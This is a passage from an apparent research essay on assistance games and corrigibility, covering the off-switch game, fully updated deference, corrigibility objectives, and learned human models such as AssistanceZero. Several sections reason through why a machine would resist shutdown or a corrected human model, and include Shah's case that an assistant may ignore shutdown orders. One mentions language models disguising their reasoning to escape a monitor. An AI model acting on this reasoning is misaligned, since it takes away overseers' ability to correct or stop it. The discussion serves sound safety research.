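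A wrong human model can produce a parallel case. Suppose every machine has the correct value for the risky action, 2 − 52θ, but one in ten interprets orders backwards, perhaps because its designers believed that people ask for the safe action when the risky one would be good for them. When θ is 1 and the human orders the safe action, such a machine assigns a probability close to 1 to θ being 0 and takes the risky action. When θ is 0 and she orders the risky action, it takes the safe one. Her best policy is to give the right order every time, which yields an expected reward of 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.05 − 2.5 = −1.1.

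An order to shut down doesn't help here either, since the faulty machine treats it as further evidence that the risky action is good. Hard-coding the machine to shut down raises the expected reward to 1.4, because the switch then works without the machine having to interpret what she meant.

A machine with the wrong reward function may learn θ perfectly and do harm because of it. If the machine instead has the wrong human model, the right reward function is among its possibilities, but the human's behaviour leads it away from that function, and the more she protests, the more confident it becomes in a wrong one.

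A human model can have this effect without being completely backwards. Gleave imagines a machine that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, it concludes that she is embarrassed by her plain tastes. Suppose it starts out 99.9 per cent sure that she prefers vanilla, and assumes that embarrassed vanilla lovers ask for chocolate 60 per cent of the time and chocolate lovers 90 per cent of the time. Each request then multiplies the odds that she prefers chocolate by only 1.5, so she has to ask 18 times before the machine considers chocolate more likely. If it assumes that vanilla lovers ask for chocolate as often as chocolate lovers do, her requests don't change the odds at all.

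### Learning first and deferring never

In these examples the machine ignores people because it is too confident. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a machine may also resist them while it is still uncertain, because it expects to learn more later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has defended this argument against Russell.

In Arbital's example, the machine starts by giving each of three utility functions, U1, U2 and U3, a probability of one third. No outcome is close to the best for all three. The machine comes to favour U1 and starts to act on it, then sees its programmers approaching the shutdown button. It assumes that they know which function is right, so it rules out U1 and gives U2 and U3 a probability of one half each.

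Suppose that the machine would score 100 by devoting itself to the right function and 0 by devoting itself to a wrong one, and that people would score 60 without its help. It has six options:

| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Continue with U1 | 0 |
| Switch to U2 | 50 |
| Switch to U3 | 50 |
| Divide its efforts between U2 and U3 | 50 |
| Shut down and leave people to pursue the right function | 60 |
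| Avoid shutdown, find out which function is right, then pursue it | 100 minus the cost of finding out |

The off-switch game leaves out the option of finding out. Without that option, the machine would shut down, even though it is much more capable than people are. If the option is available, the machine shuts down only when finding out would reduce the payoff by more than 40.

Designers might try to remove the last option by making the machine believe that it cannot learn more by watching people. This would also remove its reason to shut down. The machine defers to people because it believes they act on the right utility function, and if they do, it can learn that function by watching them. If it believes that nothing people do could resolve its uncertainty, it will act on the average of the utility functions it still considers possible.

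Russell disputes this in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which reports an exchange between him and Yudkowsky. He points out that staying on to observe is itself an action, one that might use scarce resources or block a railway line. A machine unsure whether people would permit it to observe should therefore ask. If observing is certain to be harmless, he sees nothing wrong with it. Yudkowsky answers that the machine will stop observing once it no longer expects to find evidence worth gathering, possibly long before it is certain. It can foresee that moment and protect itself in advance.

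### Why the machine would resist a better human model

The goal a machine ends up with depends on its observations and on the human model it uses to interpret them. If that model is wrong, the machine's designers will want to replace it, but the machine judges the proposed replacement using the model it already has.

The machine in the clinic used model A and became almost certain, wrongly, that the patient did not value her health. Suppose its designers discover their mistake and want to install model B, which allows for false beliefs about the test. Given the same ten responses, model B gives a probability of 0.57 that she values her health. In this example, arranging the test is worth 10 to a patient who values her health and −10 to one who does not.

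With model B, the machine would arrange the test, because it would expect a benefit of 0.57 × 10 − 0.43 × 10 = 1.4. While it still has model A, it can predict that it would do this, but it expects the result to be almost exactly −10. If it keeps model A, it will not arrange the test and the result will be 0. It therefore has nearly as strong a reason to prevent the change to model B as to prevent a harm of 10. A machine with the fixed goal of sparing this patient the test would object for the same reason. Arbital makes the general point that a machine has the same incentive to resist changes to the rule by which it learns its goal as to resist changes to a fixed goal.

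The designers can explain why they want the change, but their explanation is also human behaviour, and the machine can treat it as evidence against model A only if its prior allows model A to be wrong. A machine that started with even odds between models A and B could treat the explanation as further evidence for model B. It would still have no reason to accept a third model that it gave zero probability. The designers' testimony could also help the machine choose between models that it cannot distinguish from the patient's behaviour, such as B and C, but only if it already assumes something about when to trust designers.

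Uncertainty about the human model can thus make the machine more open to correction, within the range of possibilities its designers allowed for. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies deference to people with several kinds of bounded rationality, and likewise assumes that the human and the machine share a known prior. Its conclusion describes this assumption as unlikely to hold in real applications.

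### If the model is right, the machine needs no off switch

Shah accepts that a machine in an assistance game may refuse to be switched off, and doesn't regard this as a fault by itself. If a toddler in a rage wishes his parents dead, perfectly devoted parents would not kill themselves, because that would be bad for him. In the same way, a machine that knows what someone really wants should sometimes ignore an order to shut down.

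*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires shutdown only in specified circumstances, because the desirable behaviour may vary with the circumstances. Someone must still recognise which circumstances apply. If the machine decides whose shutdown commands to ignore, such as those of a toddler in a rage, and its model of people is wrong, it may ignore its own designers.

Another objection is that a machine will pursue a fixed goal once it has learned all it can, and that powerful machines with fixed goals are dangerous. Shah replies that people fear fixed goals because they expect to get them wrong. A machine in an assistance game has a strong reason to get the goal right before acting on it. If it had a billion years to improve the world, using a thousand of them to get one more piece of information about what people want would take a millionth of the time. That is worthwhile if the information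 has more than a one in a million chance of doubling the value of the remaining years.

If the human model is correct and the reward space contains the true reward, the machine eventually pursues the right goal, and people lose nothing by being unable to switch it off. The objection from fully updated deference matters only if the model or the reward space is wrong. Shah says that nobody knows how to specify either correctly, so he doesn't consider assistance games a solution to aligning machines with people. He also concedes that the safety margins may be very narrow, and that a machine that can't be switched off makes them narrower. But he doubts that a slightly wrong model would permit something as widely unwanted as murder.

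The remaining objection is narrower than the one Arbital seems to make, but still serious. Some researchers wanted to be able to correct the machine because they expected to get its prior wrong, and they hoped its uncertainty would give them a chance to fix the error. But the machine is only as uncertain as that prior makes it, so its uncertainty can't protect them from an error in the prior.

Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about how bad the error would be. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Russell says that the machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He adds that if the true utility function is missing but the machine finds one that differs by 0.1 per cent, people will still get at least 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve alone.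 Yudkowsky expects that any rule people can now write down would lead to a goal so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

Russell's figure measures the error by its effect on the outcome, so it already assumes that the effect is small. A human model that is 0.1 per cent wrong, or a reward function with one number 0.1 per cent out, could lead to a loss much larger than 0.1 per cent. In Carey's game, when θ was 1, changing a single sign turned a gain of 1 into a loss of 50. An off switch would gain people at most 0.1 per cent if Russell is right about the outcome, but if Yudkowsky is right, they would need one badly and the machine would not let them use it.

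Russell also rejects the charge that learning preferences merely moves the problem to another level. He argues by analogy that writing an algorithm for square roots and proving it correct is real progress over guessing each root. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he says this does not make the machine any more likely to allow itself to be shut down when the rule is wrong.

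### Making deference a separate objective

Other researchers try to make machines accept correction without relying on the machines to infer from people's behaviour that they should. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) partly takes this approach. It keeps the assistance game but adds instructions about shutdown, and requires a person's preferences about shutdown to be independent of her preferences about the task.

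Aran Nayebi goes further in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. His machine has five objectives, in order of priority:

1. Wait for the human's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only what is true.
4. Avoid effects that close off future options.
5. Do the task well.

The machine maximises a weighted sum of the five objectives, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure on the others. Suppose the task can gain or lose at most 10, and the smallest penalty the designers want to enforce for an irreversible effect is 0.1. Weights of 313, 203, 202, 201 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting scores +1 on the first objective and acting without approval scores −1, so by acting the machine loses 2 × 313 = 626 on that objective. It could gain at most 625 on truthfulness, reversibility and the task.

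In the off-switch game, a robot that was 90 per cent sure of its plan acted without consulting a human who made mistakes 20 per cent of the time, because acting was worth 8 and waiting was worth 7. Nayebi's machine would wait, since a gain of 1 is tiny compared with 626. It would also wait if it were 99.9 per cent sure, or if it were completely wrong about how often the human made mistakes. This is its main advantage over an assistance game when the human model is wrong, but it still gives up the extra 1 each time when the model is right. It also asks for approval before every action, like the household robot that Freedman and Gleave considered safe but practically useless.

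The designers must instead define what it means for the switch to work, which statements are true, and which future options the machine should preserve. They must also describe the task and predict what would have happened if the machine had done nothing. Only the task description might require them to say how behaviour reveals preferences, and a mistake there does less harm as long as the human can stop the machine.

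That last condition demands a lot of the human. Nayebi proves that a machine can accept every correction and still do more harm than good. To guarantee a benefit, he assumes that the human switches the machine off whenever she should expect its action to be worse than shutdown, given what she knows. The guarantee therefore depends on people not making an important kind of mistake, which the designers of an assistance game would instead have to predict.

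Nayebi expects real machines to learn these objectives from data, and says what remains is the ordinary difficulty of collecting enough data and evaluating the results well. His theorem for a single decision shows that the probability that the machine acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most a constant times the error in what it has learned. With the weights above, the constant is about 11. He describes the objectives as learned to a small mean squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error over all possible histories. A machine can have a small average error and still be badly wrong in a rare emergency, when people are most likely to need the switch.

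The guarantee also weakens over time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the formula for repeated decisions contains a factor of about 171 after 100 rounds and about 2.3 million after 1,000. The guarantee is therefore of little use for a machine that works for years, unless the errors are extremely small.

### Adding deference to an existing goal

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) starts with almost any goal and changes it so that the machine accepts correction. In the paper's example, a machine has to reach a target and must cross a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. A button elsewhere disables such requests. Suppose that going straight to the target and refusing any request is worth 10, making a detour to the button is worth 8, and going straight to the target but accepting requests is worth 5. A machine with the original goal would go straight to the target and refuse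 any request. If the designers forbade refusal, it would make the detour.

Hudson first lets the machine refuse shutdown without penalty, so it has no reason to spend effort on the button. He then rewards each route as if the machine had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight and accepting is worth 10.1, going straight and refusing 10, and the detour at most 8.1. The machine therefore goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked. It receives the whole reward when it chooses the action, so it has nothing to gain later by protecting its goal.

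This works whether the original goal is right or wrong. A machine in the clinic could keep model A's mistaken view of the patient and still let its designers install model B. It would act on the wrong goal until they noticed the mistake, but it would have no reason to hide the mistake or stop them from correcting it. Hudson reports that the method produced the intended behaviour in gridworlds. In an experiment with language models, a prompt-only version greatly reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to keep a monitor from catching them and shutting them down.

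The designers must specify which channels are legitimate, so that the machine accepts a new goal through those channels but not from a thief. They must also ensure that every other way of preventing a correction leaves the machine at least slightly worse off, because it would have no reason to avoid one that didn't. The machine must also accurately predict how much it would have gained by refusing.

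*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes that a machine's only goal should be to keep a particular person, its principal, able to notice and fix its flaws. The machine does other tasks as part of that goal. In one example, it considers closing a refrigerator door that it finds open. The principal might conceivably want the food to get warm, but she can still warm it later if the machine closes the door, so a wrong guess about her preferences does little harm.

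Such a machine needs to know less about what she wants, but it must still know what she can notice, understand and undo. If it wrongly assumes that she reads every entry in its log, it may record a dangerous change on page 400 and conclude that it has given her a chance to object.

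## Assistance games with learned human models

Designers wrote most of the human models so far, and had to guess how far ahead people plan, what they know and how often they make mistakes. They could instead train a model on recordings of people. But the same recorded behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and mistakes, so every attempt to learn a human model has needed some other source of information.

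### Learning what a player believes

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) starts from the idea that many apparent mistakes are sensible actions based on false beliefs about the world. A driver who skids on an icy road may have braked correctly for the grip she thought she had.

Their method begins with tasks whose rewards the researchers already know. It assumes that a person is Boltzmann-rational given her beliefs about how the world works, and looks for the beliefs that make her recorded actions most probable. It then uses those beliefs to interpret her behaviour when her goal is unknown. One known task is not enough, because if she only flies towards a single target, her actions fit the belief that everything she does leads straight to it. With several targets, one set of beliefs has to explain her behaviour in all of the tasks.

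In a simulated grid, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards of people with false beliefs, but succeeded once it could use the learned beliefs. A rival method that learned beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than inverse reinforcement learning with the learned beliefs. Reddy and colleagues say that their own method could in principle work without known rewards, but that the correct beliefs then usually become too difficult to learn.

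They also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, with nine landing sites as the known tasks. The players flew as if gravity were weaker than it was, and the method inferred that they expected a slower game. An assistant then worked out where each player expected her action to take the spacecraft and chose the action that would really take it there. Players landed significantly more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

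This shows that the learned beliefs were useful, though nobody could check them against the players' actual beliefs. In continuous tasks like this one, the model of a player's beliefs had at most seven parameters. The researchers therefore chose in advance what a player could be wrong about, and used the data only to estimate how wrong the player was.

### Learning biases together with goals

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried not to assume in advance what kind of mistakes people make. They modelled a person's planning with a neural network, so that training could adjust both the network and the rewards to reproduce the person's behaviour.

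When the researchers trained both from scratch, a perfect planner that pursued the inferred rewards earned between −4 and 3 per cent of the reward it could have earned. They therefore added assumptions, always including that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. In one version, they also assumed that the person is close to rational, and first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner. In another, they trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards before it had to infer the rewards behind 1,000 more.

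These experiments used simulated people moving around a grid. Some were rational, and others were short-sighted, over- or underconfident about their moves, or prone to hyperbolic discounting. Each type was simulated with and without Boltzmann noise. Inferring rewards with the help of known tasks achieved 89.5 per cent of the maximum reward on average, compared with about 86 per cent when assuming near-rationality. A network trained to imitate Boltzmann-rational people achieved 79.7 per cent, and one trained to imitate perfectly rational people achieved 67.0 per cent.

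The network was only an approximate planner, and this had a cost. For a perfectly rational person, an exact planning calculation led to 98.1 per cent of the possible reward, compared with about 87 per cent for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss dwarfs the benefit of learning people's biases. Averaging their detailed results separately for people with and without noise gives a more mixed picture:

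| Simulated people | Exact planner that assumes rationality | Planner learned from known rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 95.8% | 86.6% |
| With noise | 48.1% | 92.5% |

Without noise, the exact planner did better than the learned planner for every type of person, including those whose biases it ignored. A network that assumed rationality had similar success, which the researchers suggest is because a person who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, whatever route she took. With noise, the learned planner did better for five of the six types.

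Shah told Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast that he had expected known rewards to help much more than assuming near-rationality. He also said he could not formally define what it means to plan "the same way" in different environments, because a planner with a separate rule for each environment is technically still one planner. In practice, he relied on neural networks' tendency to learn simple rules.

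Filan mentioned a way to give real people tasks with known rewards. Economists sometimes pay participants in lottery tickets, because two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who maximises expected utility and wants to win. But this also assumes that people choose that way, and someone who misjudges probabilities might not value the tickets like this.

### A building assistant for Minecraft

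*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a learned human model in a far larger assistance game than anyone had solved before. The game has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier games. A person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan.

The building site has 11 × 10 × 10 = 1,100 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The reward parameter θ is the target house. Whenever either player places or breaks a block, both gain 1 if the change brings the building a step closer to the target and lose 1 if it takes it a step further away. The target houses came from a collection designed by participants in an earlier study, and the researchers kept some of them back for testing.

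The researchers first tried PPO, a standard method of reinforcement learning by trial and error. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by stopping the human from building so that it could do the work itself. The assistant trained with their best version of PPO built only 7 per cent of the house.

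AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. A neural network takes the history of the game and produces four things:

- the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house
- the probability of each action that the human might take next
- a first estimate of which actions the assistant should take
- the total reward to expect from this point on

The assistant then looks ahead with a search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. The search tries an action for the assistant, draws a human response from the predicted probabilities, and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible houses. It repeats this many times and favours the actions it explored most.

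Suppose the network gives a probability of 80 per cent that a position belongs to a brick wall. Placing a brick there has an expected immediate reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the probability is 40 per cent, the expected reward is −0.2, and the assistant would do better to help dig the foundation, which requires little knowledge of the plan. Meanwhile, the human's next few blocks may show where the wall goes.

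Training uses simulated humans. The computer chooses the house each one builds, so it can correct the network's predictions against the true plan. With one such human, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27 per cent of the house. The simulated human had to place or break 158 blocks, down from 200, and the two completed 80 per cent of the house, compared with 71 per cent when the human built alone.

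### Eight models of a builder

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two of them learned to build a given house purely by maximising reward. One used PPO and approximated a Boltzmann-rational person, and the other used AlphaZero.

Three more models learned to imitate five people from recordings of 18 sessions in which they built houses. The people worked alone in half the sessions, and an experienced player helped them in the other half. One model learned from the solo sessions, one from the assisted sessions and one from both.

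The last three models added planning to each of these imitations with a method called piKL, which searches for actions that earn a high reward but favours those to which the imitation assigns a high probability. The table compares the models when they build alone. *Cross-entropy* is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to what people did, so a lower figure means better predictions.

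| Human model | Cross-entropy | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reward only (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation of all recordings | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| The same imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

A cross-entropy of 1.89 means that the typical probability assigned to each real action was about 15 per cent, while 12.23 means it was about 1 in 200,000. The models that only maximised reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Pure imitation gave the best predictions but built too slowly, which the researchers think is because small errors accumulate. Planning largely corrected the slowness and made the predictions only slightly worse.

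The researchers then trained an assistant with each human model and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with imitation and planning did best overall, and those trained with the reward-only models did worst. So the model that best predicted single actions was not the best for training an assistant, which fits Milli and Dragan's proof that better predictions can give worse inferences.

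The researchers still had to choose how much planning to add. With more planning, the model finished 82 per cent of the house in ten minutes, rather than 65 per cent, but predicted people slightly less well. They chose a value in between, at which the model built at close to people's real speed. They could measure this only because they knew what each person was trying to build.

### Tests with real builders

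Laidlaw and colleagues compared their AssistanceZero assistant with two others, trained in ways that resemble the early stages of training for chatbots and coding assistants. One learned to predict the human's next action without seeing the plan, and acted only when it was confident, like software that completes a programmer's code. The other also learned to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the recordings. With a simulated builder, these two built 2 to 3 per cent of the house. AssistanceZero built 26 per cent and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179.

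In one study, 16 real people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the assistant that imitated an experienced player, with the AssistanceZero assistant, and with an experienced human helper, in an order that varied between participants. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the imitating assistant 1.7, the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 and the human helper 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When a participant broke one or two blocks it had placed wrongly, it would break several other incorrect blocks itself.

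The researchers did not compare their method with reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly because people would find it hard to say whether a single step to the left was helpful. The study therefore shows that assistance games can work on this scale, but not that they work better than the usual way of training chatbots.

The researchers also assigned the participants' goals, giving each person a randomly selected house that the game could show as a translucent blueprint. The five people in the training recordings had a blueprint too. If one of them put a brick where the blueprint showed glass, the human model could learn that people sometimes make this mistake, without having to infer whether that person would have preferred brick.

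In the kitchen, there is no assigned goal to show whether the woman really wants coffee at ten in the evening. Designers could train a model on assigned tasks and then apply it to people's own goals, but they would have to assume that people plan in the same way for both. Assigned tasks can show how people slip, misjudge the controls or fail to plan ahead, but they show much less about temptation, since few people asked to copy a house will be tempted to build a different one.

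The game also guarantees that the assistant's reward space contains the true goal. Every possible θ is a complete house in which each block counts equally. No θ describes a builder who cares more about the roof than the garden wall, or who changes her mind halfway through.

### When the person learns too

During AssistanceZero's training, the simulated human follows a fixed policy, so she does not get better at working with the assistant. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a repeated game in which both players learn. Their assistant sees the reward after every round, which the robot in the original game could not use. This lets it approach the guarantee of 63 per cent of the best fixed pair's reward without a model of the human.

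The new algorithms run in polynomial time and avoid searching through the exponentially many pairs of policies. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their total shortfall from the 63 per cent guarantee over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4). Halving the bound on the average shortfall per round therefore takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players start with a shared table of policies, the total grows no faster than √T, and halving the bound takes only four times as many rounds.

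The human's part is demanding. In each round, she feeds all her past preferences into an algorithm that computes a policy for each player, and then follows hers. The assistant does not see the policy computed for it and has to learn a good response from the rewards. Her algorithm rarely changes policy, so that the assistant has time to learn.

The human's preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does. This excludes, for example, a woman who comes to like coffee because her robot keeps serving it. The researchers prove that learning has fundamental limits when preferences can respond in this way. Their guarantee relies on a prescribed rule for the human's behavior instead of a model of how people behave.

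### Language models as assistants and users

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chatbots with assistance games instead of human ratings. They argue that ratings can reward an answer that fools the rater. Rating one answer at a time also gives a chatbot little reason to ask what the user meant.

In their proposed game, the actions are messages and θ is a written description of a task, such as planning a trip on a small budget. A language model that sees the description plays the user, perhaps after further training on real conversations. The assistant sees only the user's messages. When the conversation ends, another language model reads the description and judges whether the assistant has completed the task. This gives the assistant a reason to ask questions, and it gains less by fooling the user because the judge compares the result with the description. For programming, θ could be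 a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user, which would encourage the assistant to look for bugs that the user would not notice.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar design in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They started with WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had a language model summarise what each user wanted. A simulated user received this summary, but the assistant did not. Two other language models also received the summary and scored each conversation from 0 to 10. Training raised the assistant's score.

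The researchers varied only the simulated user. In a study with 283 people, an assistant trained with a language model that was simply told to play a user did no better than the original assistant, winning 51 per cent of comparisons. An assistant trained with a simulated user that had learned from real users' messages won 58 per cent of comparisons with the original and 57 per cent with the assistant trained on role-play. Language models that play users tend to write clear, cooperative messages, whereas real people skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get frustrated.

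Role-playing users with a larger language model did not clearly improve results. When the simulated users were trained on real messages, increasing their size from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate against the original from 68 to 75 per cent on a benchmark of real tasks. The advantage of these trained simulators over role-play on this benchmark was largest in creative writing and was not significant in mathematics or coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user.

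These results are good evidence that data can improve a human model in ways that matter to real people. But the summaries of what users wanted are inferred from behaviour, so if someone asked for help with a plan she would regret, the summary may well record the plan as her goal. A language model now fills the role of the blueprint, and the way it infers people's wishes from their words becomes a normative assumption that no designer wrote down.

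Several papers from October 2026 develop simulated users further. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes how a simulator rewarded only for covering its task could put all the information into its first message. An assistant trained with such a user would have little need to ask questions, so the researchers also reward natural behaviour. In *MIMESIS* (2026), an agent trains by talking repeatedly to a fixed, learned simulator. The method also turns the simulator's private thoughts and reactions into coaching notes, though the agent sees only the conversation when replying.

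*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes a simulator that also evaluates each answer, with the aim of matching real people's ratings. Using the simulator's ratings as the assistant's reward could bring back the problem that Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to avoid, because a perfect simulator of a user who can be fooled will give high ratings to answers that fool her.

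### Whether a trained network plays by the rules of the game

Shah likes assistance games as a framework but doubts they offer a solution if very capable machines come from scaling up deep learning. Training a neural network amounts to searching for a program that scores well on the training data. For the safety arguments to apply, that program must itself be uncertain about what people want and learn more by watching them. But many programs behave the same way on the training data, and only some reason like this. Shah would be more enthusiastic if machines seemed likely to work by explicit planning or search.

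One chatbot may ask a woman whether she wants coffee because it is unsure and her answer would help it decide. Another may ask the same thing because questions at that point in a conversation earned high scores in training. Nobody could tell them apart in ordinary conversations, but they might respond very differently to an order to shut down. The proof that an uncertain robot lets a rational human switch it off applies only to the first chatbot.

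AssistanceZero offers a partial answer because it represents its uncertainty about the goal as explicit probabilities. The search uses them to choose actions, and the designers can compare them with the true house. But Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the assistant with the search turned off, so that the network chose each action directly, and it built 27.3 per cent of the house, about the same as with the search. Once trained, the assistant could therefore help about as well without explicitly calculating what its uncertainty implied. A version of the network without memory contributed almost nothing. This suggests that the assistant depends on what the human has done so far, but it doesn't show that the assistant reasons about her goal as the game prescribes.

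If designers required the assistant to use the search for every action, they would know how it got from its beliefs about the goal to its choice. But those beliefs would still come from a trained network, which might be wrong about a house unlike any in its training data. The assistants that Suh and colleagues trained have even less structure. Training makes highly scored replies more likely, and the assistants produce no separate estimate of the user's goal for anyone to inspect.
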